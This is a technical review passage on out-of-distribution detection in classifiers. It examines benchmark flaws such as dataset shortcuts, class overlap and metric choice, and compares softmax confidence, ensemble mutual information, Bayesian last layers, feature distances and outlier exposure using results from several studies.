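| Score | FPR@95, MNIST digits | FPR@95, house numbers | FPR@95, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
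| Softmax confidence | 57.2% | 59.1% | 58.9% |
| MDSEns | 2.8% | 82.6% | 95.9% |
| GRAM | 53.5% | 20.1% | 92.7% |

MDSEns separated handwritten digits from photographs almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on new kinds of objects. Early layers respond to edges and textures, so a score that includes them can easily distinguish a white digit on a black background from a photograph. Softmax confidence did about equally well on all three datasets. It uses only the final logits, which probably contain less of this low-level information. Tests on far OOD images can therefore make scores based on many layers look better than softmax confidence, even if those scores are worse at detecting new classes.

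Whether this is a fault depends on the use. MDSEns would be a good way to detect digits if they could reach a photograph classifier, but its result on MNIST is no evidence that it would detect a new kind of animal.

Ahmed and Courville recommend taking the known and unknown classes from the same dataset, so that differences between datasets give little help in detecting the unknown class. With CIFAR-10, researchers would leave out one class at a time, train a classifier on the other nine, and test whether it detects the missing class. For harder tests, they propose groups of closely related ImageNet classes: 12 types of hound, ten of car, nine of snake, six of spider and six of fungus. In their experiments with held-out classes, a classifier's accuracy on the remaining classes did not predict how well softmax confidence detected the missing one, which matches the brain-signal results for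 different movements.

Zhang and colleagues object that splitting a small dataset this way leaves too few classes to represent realistic problems. Instead, each of their near groups includes a dataset from the same source as the known images. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from a larger collection called Tiny Images, so their photographs have a similar style.

OpenOOD's other two benchmarks penalize detectors that rely on low-level shortcuts. They add altered or unusual images of the known classes to the in-distribution test images, including blurred photographs, drawings and newly collected photographs. A detector that reacts to blur or artistic style will raise false alarms on these images. Zhang and colleagues report that this setting was a significant challenge for every method they tested.

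### Known objects in the OOD images

An OOD dataset can also contain objects from the known classes. Ahmed and Courville noticed that Tiny ImageNet, a common OOD dataset for CIFAR-10, includes dogs, cats, frogs and birds, all of which are CIFAR-10 classes. For OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scene collection Places365 because they overlapped with the known classes.

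Comparing class names doesn't find every test image that contains a known object. A photograph labelled as an unknown flower might also show a bee, which is an ImageNet class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO, a dataset of 5,879 images, in 2023 to deal with this problem for ImageNet. They inspected the photographs by hand to remove any that showed known objects.

Images of known classes in an OOD dataset can reverse a comparison between detectors. Suppose that they make up 20% of the dataset. A detector that perfectly separates new classes from known ones will score these images like any others of known classes, so its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. A detector that ignores class and instead identifies which dataset each photograph came from would have an AUROC of 1, although it wrongly rejects every known object in the OOD dataset.

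William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky introduced ImageNet-OOD in 2024. It addresses both class overlap and differences in style by taking non-overlapping classes from the larger ImageNet collection. Li and colleagues say it separates semantic shift from covariate shift more cleanly than earlier benchmarks. Its results still need careful interpretation for networks pre-trained on that collection.

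### Separating hard benchmarks from impossible ones

A low AUROC can mean that a score is poor or that the network's features do not distinguish the two datasets. Long and colleagues argue that some benchmarks ask for the impossible. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a trained linear classifier responds only to directions in which the averages of the known classes differ. They call the set of these directions the semantic difference space:

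$$S = \text{span}\{\mu_i - \mu_j\}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average input of class $i$. If an unknown class has the same average as a known class in every direction within $S$, the two cannot be told apart from the classifier's outputs, no matter how much they differ in other directions.

The known classes therefore determine which OOD images make a fair test. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so an ImageNet classifier has to learn features such as ear shape and coat texture. Long and colleagues therefore accept an unseen breed as a valid OOD class for ImageNet. They consider it inappropriate for CIFAR-10, which has a single dog class. A simpler reason to exclude it there is that "dog" is still the correct label.

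Their proposal has a drawback as a general rule for choosing OOD images, because a benchmark that leaves out everything the classifier cannot detect would hide failures that matter in use. For example, a classifier for airplanes, cats and trucks may be unable to detect dogs as OOD, but people could still show it dogs. Real networks also often learn more than their task requires, so the theory may class some detectable images as undetectable.

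Measuring a benchmark's difficulty is more useful than excluding hard cases. Long and colleagues propose the OOD Separability Probe, which measures how separable a benchmark's known and OOD images are. Using it, they found flaws in some existing benchmarks and identified others as worth further study.

The oracle that Li and colleagues trained on both known and OOD features can similarly provide an approximate limit on detection performance. They applied it to networks of increasing size, up to a very large version of DINOv2. Even with that network, the oracle's AUROC for separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD stayed below 0.95, and the best existing score did worse. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 on this pair would therefore be closer to the approximate limit than to a perfect AUROC of 1.

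### The survey of 14 ImageNet networks

Li and colleagues surveyed 14 ImageNet networks and found that softmax confidence accepted about two thirds of OOD images as in-distribution. The maximum logit, entropy and energy score did little better, each accepting over 60% on average. These results appear much worse than the AUROCs in OpenOOD.

Much of the contrast between the survey and OpenOOD comes from the choice of measure. If the uncertainty scores of familiar and OOD images follow normal distributions with the same variance, an AUROC of 0.81 corresponds to accepting about two thirds of OOD images at the 95% threshold. The two sources may therefore describe similar performance, but only the survey shows how many OOD images are accepted when a user can tolerate few false alarms.

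The survey also shows that the better score can depend on the OOD dataset. The table gives the share of OOD images accepted for two of the networks.

| Network | OOD images | Accepted, softmax confidence | Accepted, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Textures | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| DINOv2, largest version | Textures | 48.0% | 34.4% |
| DINOv2, largest version | ImageNet-OOD | 56.2% | 44.8% |

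The maximum logit accepted fewer OOD images than softmax confidence for all 14 networks on Textures, but more for all four ResNets on ImageNet-OOD. Someone who tested a ResNet only on Textures would conclude that the maximum logit is clearly better, even though it is slightly worse at detecting new object classes on ImageNet-OOD, which is a cleaner test. DINOv2 did better with the maximum logit on both datasets.

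### When accepting another dataset is correct

Image benchmarks can have the same problem as Li and colleagues' test of the language model BART, described earlier. When BART's uncertainty scores were used to detect out-of-distribution inputs, nearly all the sentence pairs from SNLI, the dataset based on image captions, were accepted. Li and colleagues count all of these as errors, even though BART's training dataset, Multi-NLI, covers many genres, including fiction and transcribed conversations.

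The result shows that the scores do not separate the two datasets. It does not show that BART should have rejected the SNLI pairs, because the same three labels (follows, contradicts or neither) still apply. If BART labels 90% of them correctly, for example, rejecting all of them would discard nine correct answers for every error avoided. Whether accepting them is a mistake depends on BART's accuracy on SNLI, which the FPR@95 does not measure. Counting acceptance as failure also conflicts with Li and colleagues' own recommendation that a model should often handle mild covariate shifts instead of flagging them.

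The other text dataset, QNLI, is better evidence of a failure. Each example pairs a question with a sentence that may contain the answer, so there is no claim for the sentence to support or contradict. Most of these pairs still passed as in-distribution. But QNLI also differs from Multi-NLI in style and source, so the change of task may not be the only cause.

### Which claims can a benchmark support?

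A natural-image benchmark can support a claim that one score is better than another for a particular network and particular OOD images. For near OOD images on CIFAR-10, KNN beat softmax confidence by 2.6 points. Each score varied by only about 0.2 to 0.3 points between training runs, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the gap.

A benchmark can also show that a detector is unreliable. If a detector misses most images from new classes in a carefully checked dataset, we can't assume it will detect new classes in general. Success is harder to generalise, because a detector that catches digits, textures and plants may still miss many other kinds of images.

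The ranking of detection scores on one type of network may not hold on another. ASH and ReAct were the two best scores on an ImageNet ResNet-50, but Zhang and colleagues found that both did much worse on two vision transformers, while RMDS did better. The transformers were about five points more accurate than the ResNet but were not clearly better at detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because researchers designed most scores for convolutional networks.

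Rankings can also change with the kind of data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one study of medical images in which no score beat softmax confidence across all sources of failure, and another in which feature-based scores did best. Absolute performance can change even more. Softmax confidence had near-OOD AUROCs of 76% to 88% on the photograph benchmarks, but medians of 55% to 67% on brain signals.

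A detector can have a high AUROC even if its scores don't distinguish well between types of OOD data. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested CIFAR-10 detectors on butterflies, digits, and flipped and adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images. AUROCs were high across the types of OOD data, but the scores for different types overlapped heavily, so they were a poor guide to an image's type. The type matters because a butterfly needs a new label, but a flipped photograph of a car does not.

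The AUROC also does not depend on how common unknown inputs are, which Ahmed and Courville consider a reason not to rely on it when unknown inputs are rare. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar images and catches 60% of unknown ones. If 100 out of 10,000 images are unknown, it raises 495 false alarms and 60 correct ones, so 11% of its alarms are correct. If half of the images are unknown, 92% of its alarms are correct, although its AUROC is the same.

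## Do ensembles, Bayesian methods or feature distances do better?

Ensembles, Bayesian methods and feature distances can all beat softmax confidence, but none does so reliably. A better detector would have to avoid both flagging familiar inputs because their labels are ambiguous and accepting unknown inputs because the classifier labels them confidently. Most of these methods reduce the first error. They reduce the second only if several networks disagree about the unknown input, or if its features differ from those of the training data.

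### Splitting entropy into ambiguity and disagreement

Deep ensembles (separately trained networks), Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian methods each give several predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ for an input, with average $\bar p$. Bayesian methods get theirs by sampling networks from a posterior, a distribution over the weights that could explain the training data.

As in the earlier cat-and-dog example, the entropy of the average prediction splits into an aleatoric part, the expected entropy, and an epistemic part, the mutual information $I$:

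$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p^{(m)}) + I$$

The table shows three cases with two networks and two classes, in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.

| Predictions of the two networks | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

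The first two rows match the earlier example of an ambiguous digit and a shoe. Both have the same total entropy, but their mutual information differs by about 0.64 nats.

The bottom row could be an unknown input that both networks confidently give the same label. Its mutual information is 0, so this measure can't distinguish it from a clear digit. A little disagreement would reveal it. If four of five networks predict (0.99, 0.01) and the fifth predicts (0.01, 0.99), the mutual information is 0.45. But nothing in ordinary training makes the networks disagree about unknown inputs. On the half-moons dataset, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that a deep ensemble was uncertain only along the decision boundary, which they attributed to a lack of diversity among its networks. If every network in an ensemble learned the same misleading features as the network that confidently labelled dogs as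 trucks, the ensemble would make the same mistake.

### How well does mutual information detect unknown images?

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) compared mutual information with two other measures of disagreement. One is the average squared difference between each network's probabilities and the average prediction. The other depends on which class each network ranks highest, and is zero when all the networks choose the same class.

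They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and produced the groups of predictions in three ways: an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout before the last layer, and a Laplace approximation of the last layer's posterior. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three runs.

| OOD images | Method | Mutual information | Squared difference | Disagreement on top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 82.9% | 82.2% | 70.2% |
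| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 86.0% | 85.2% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 84.5% | 83.6% | 80.8% |
| Places365 | Dropout | 83.7% | 82.8% | 71.4% |
| Places365 | Ensemble | 85.6% | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Places365 | Laplace | 86.3% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| SVHN | Dropout | 83.5% | 83.0% | 70.1% |
| SVHN | Ensemble | 87.2% | 86.8% | 77.6% |
| SVHN | Laplace | 86.5% | 85.6% | 82.6% |

Mutual information was best in every row, though it led the squared difference by only 0.4 to 1.3 points. Disagreement on the top class did much worse, probably because it ignores differences in confidence between networks. If one network predicts (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.6, 0.4), they choose the same class, so this measure is zero, but their mutual information is 0.06.

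The choice of measure mattered more on ImageNet. With dropout and house numbers as the OOD images, the AUROC was 96.9% for mutual information and 58.0% for the squared difference. An approximation from Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, suggests why:

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\text{Var}[p_k]}{\bar p_k}$$

Here $\text{Var}[p_k]$ is the variance of class $k$'s probability across the networks. The squared difference adds up these variances without dividing by the average probability, so it gives little weight to disagreement about improbable classes. Suppose one network spreads its probability evenly over 100 classes and another over 100 different ones. Their mutual information is 0.69, eleven times as high as for the pair of predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), but their squared difference is 0.005, compared with 0.045 for that pair. With 1,000 known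 classes, unknown images may often produce such scattered disagreement.

Hofman and colleagues compared mutual information only with other measures of disagreement, so these results do not show that it beats softmax confidence. Mukhoti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 88.1% using softmax confidence alone, higher than any of the CIFAR-100 results above. But the networks were trained differently, so this doesn't show that confidence is better.

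Toure and Stephens compared softmax confidence with mutual information, using the same sampled networks for both. For a classifier of clothing images shown handwritten Japanese characters, the AUROC was 66.5% for softmax confidence and 72.4% for mutual information. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, with newborns as the OOD patients, the AUROCs were 68.8% and 80.2%. Using the approximation itself as the score did slightly better than mutual information, at 73.5% and 81.5% on the two tasks. These improvements are substantial, but both tasks used small networks with two hidden layers.

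On a larger scale, *probly* (2026) tested uncertainty methods on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet as the known data. Deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at detecting both near and far OOD images. Evidential models, which are single networks trained to output a distribution over class probabilities, were among the worst. Such comparisons also depend on how uncertainty is measured. Manchingal (2025) points out in *Epistemic Deep Learning* that researchers often use mutual information for Bayesian models but variance for ensembles, which makes the methods hard to compare.

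### When ambiguity leaks into disagreement

In theory, label ambiguity has no effect on mutual information once there is enough data. Suppose a model has seen $n$ inputs of one kind, and a share $p$ of them belonged to class A. The plausible values for the probability of A then have a variance of about $p(1-p)/n$. Putting this into the approximation gives

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{np} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n(1-p)}\right] = \frac{1}{2n}$$

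The share $p$ cancels, so the mutual information depends only on the amount of data. After 100 examples, it is about 0.005 whether the inputs are clear or ambiguous. For a kind of input the model has never seen, with all probabilities equally plausible, it is 0.19.

Real networks may not separate the two so cleanly. Toure and Stephens replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones, which makes labels less certain without changing the images. They then divided the relative change in mutual information by the relative change in expected entropy. This ratio would be 0 if label noise affected only expected entropy. It never exceeded 0.04 when they trained all layers of a CIFAR-10 network with a Bayesian method. But it was between 0.74 and 1.83 when they froze a pretrained network and made only its last layer Bayesian, so label noise changed both quantities by similar proportions.

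They attribute the difference to the frozen features, which had not been trained to produce meaningful variation between predictions. The comparison also involved different network designs, so it does not isolate this cause. The result is still a reason for caution with Bayesian last layers, which are popular because they need little compute. They may leave some ambiguous familiar inputs looking unfamiliar.

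Network size also matters. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that, in ensembles trained on digits, using wider networks lowered mutual information for clear digits, ambiguous digits and clothing. The average difference between digits and clothing shrank too. The paper's hypothesis is that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble, so separately trained wide networks differ less. The AUROC still rose slightly, which is possible because AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked. For similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, the paper cites a study by Fellaji and Pennerath that found detection became markedly worse.

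### Does more data make Bayesian detection worse?

Li and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong quantity for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. With unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior narrows until only one set of weights is plausible. Networks sampled from it then agree on every input, so mutual information is zero everywhere, even for out-of-distribution inputs.

They illustrated this with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They kept its features fixed and trained a last layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Laplace approximation for the posterior. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, until it was close to an ordinary network's.

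The calculation with $n$ examples suggests the opposite. More data lowers the mutual information of known inputs but leaves that of unknown inputs at 0.19, so detection improves. The results differ because the calculation treats each kind of input separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all inputs. Training on photographs of dogs and trucks therefore also affects how sure the model is about a bird.

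One reply to Li and colleagues is that the posterior doesn't have to narrow where the data don't constrain the model. In the earlier two-coordinate linear classifier, suppose $x_2$ is zero in every training example. The weight for $x_2$ then has no effect on training predictions, so its variance stays at its initial value, say 10, no matter how much data the model gets. Even if the weight for $x_1$ is known exactly, the confidence at $(1, 3)$ is only 0.58, compared with 0.88 at $(1, 0)$.

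Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that this happens in neural networks. When some input features are linear combinations of others, the posterior does not narrow in certain directions. Inputs that vary along these directions get almost arbitrary predictions, which made accurate Bayesian networks perform worse than ordinary ones under covariate shift. The same behaviour could help detection, since sampled networks' predictions will tend to differ on such inputs. Andrew Gordon Wilson co-wrote both this paper and the one by Li and colleagues.

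The constructed case in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, described earlier, also supports the reply. Hofman and colleagues are more cautious, citing Li and colleagues' criticism as a caveat to their own results without trying to rebut it.

The reply shows that the posterior does not always narrow, but the remaining uncertainty helps only with unknown inputs that vary in directions the training data do not constrain. Photographs of airplanes, dogs and trucks probably vary at least slightly in most of a ResNet's feature directions, so enough of them would narrow the last layer's posterior in almost every direction. If an unknown image has the same features as a known one, every possible last layer gives both the same output, so no posterior over that layer can separate them. The members of an ensemble of whole networks can disagree more because they can learn different features.

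Li and colleagues' experiment is also weaker evidence against mutual information than they suggest. Their plots show softmax confidence averaged over the posterior, and this average reflects label ambiguity as well as disagreement between models. A narrower posterior must lower mutual information overall, but the experiment does not show whether mutual information still ranks unknown inputs above known ones.

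### Distances and densities in feature space

Feature-based scores ignore the class probabilities. The Mahalanobis distance uses the final-layer features $z$ and the average features $\mu_c$ of each known class:

$$s(x) = \min_c\, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training features around their class averages. Dividing by it gives more weight to differences in directions where known inputs vary little. A Gaussian mixture density score also uses class averages, with one normal distribution for each class, while nearest-neighbour methods make no assumption about the shape of the classes.

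None of these scores depends directly on how certain the label is. An ambiguous digit can look familiar if the training data contain many digits like it, which is why the density score of Mukhoti and colleagues gave overlapping values to clear and ambiguous digits.

However, a score that summarises each class by its average can still penalise ambiguous inputs. Suppose the features are a single number. Clear 4s are centred at −4, clear 9s at 4, and ambiguous digits at 0, all with a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of each class is ambiguous, the digits labelled 4 have an average of −3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.56. An ambiguous digit at 0 is then 2.3 standard deviations from the nearest class average, while an unknown input at −7 is 2.2 away and so looks more familiar. A nearest-neighbour method would correctly rank the ambiguous digit as more familiar, because training examples are about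 20 times denser near 0 than near −7.

DUQ, a method from van Amersfoort and colleagues, has a milder form of this problem. It gives each class a score between 0 and 1 that falls as the input's features move away from that class's centre. The scores need not sum to one, so an unknown input can get a score near 0 for every class. But the training loss pushes each score towards the probability of that class. For a digit equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, the ideal scores are 0.5 for both, so the digit looks less familiar than a clear one. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity.

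None of these methods can distinguish out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution ones when their features overlap. In a test by Mukhoti and colleagues, feature density separated images of digits from images of clothing with a constrained ResNet-18, but the densities overlapped with LeNet and VGG-16, which had no such constraint.

DUQ addresses this with a penalty that keeps the classifier's response to small input changes from becoming too strong or too weak. On the half-moons, the penalty made DUQ certain near the training data and uncertain elsewhere. Results were much worse without it, or with only an upper limit on the response. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation for the penalty's effect speculative, because it controls sensitivity in only one direction at each point. A CIFAR-10 image can vary in 3,072 directions, so a network could still fail to respond to changes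 in the others.

### Irrelevant feature directions

Even when known and unknown inputs have different features, a distance can separate them poorly because it includes random variation in many irrelevant directions. Suppose known features vary independently around one class average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and unknown features differ only by a shift of 4 in a single direction. A distance that uses only that direction has an AUROC of 0.995. With 31 irrelevant directions added, the AUROC falls to about 0.88, and with 511 added, to about 0.64, even though the features contain the same information in each case.

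In the test described earlier, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using OOD images to select the relevant directions. Methods for finding these directions from known data alone have had limited success. Li and colleagues tested the relative Mahalanobis distance, which is designed to discount directions that are irrelevant to the known classes, and ViM, which combines features with logits. On ImageNet-OOD, both beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance for ResNets. For vision transformers, they barely improved detection or made it worse, and selecting directions using OOD images still worked far better.

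Combining scores does not reliably solve the problem either. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence after putting them on the same scale. The combination helped some networks detect images from Textures, where the two scores made different mistakes, but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

A density model of the images avoids the classifier's features, but it may respond to the wrong properties. Li and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained diffusion transformer, which generates images by removing noise, and scored each image by how badly the network predicted the noise. This worked fairly well for iNaturalist but failed completely for Textures, because the network could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately without having trained on them.

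### Training on examples of the unknown

Another way to catch confident mistakes is to show the network some unknown inputs during training. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\ell(f(x'), u)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $u$ gives every known class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. With ten classes, the ideal confidence is 0.1 for an outlier, while a digit that could be a 4 or a 9 should still get 0.5, so softmax confidence could separate unknown inputs from ambiguous ones. With two classes, both targets are 0.5, so the ideal confidence no longer separates them.

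Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection for most OOD datasets with new classes, but not for MNIST digits, probably because the outliers were ordinary photographs. It also lowered accuracy on familiar images, and by over 10% on altered CIFAR-10 images and on photographs of the same classes from other sources. Training the network to be uncertain about a wide range of images apparently made it uncertain about unusual images of known classes too. Where covariate shift is common, the loss of accuracy could outweigh the improvement in detection.

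An extra class for unknown inputs has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and put cups and skyscrapers in an "unknown" class. The network recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unknown, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In this experiment, training on the unknown class gave little help with images that resemble a known class, which are the ones that most need detecting.

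### Larger pretrained networks

Larger networks and broader pretraining usually improve detection, but some feature overlap remains. Li and colleagues compared 12 networks, up to the largest version of DINOv2, and found that overlap on ImageNet-OOD shrank extremely slowly as the networks grew.

At every network size, the best of six detectors, which included softmax confidence, energy and the Mahalanobis distance, performed well below the oracle's approximate limit. Choosing feature directions using the OOD images would have closed much of the gap. So even the largest network's features contained useful information about unknown images that none of the six scores fully captured.
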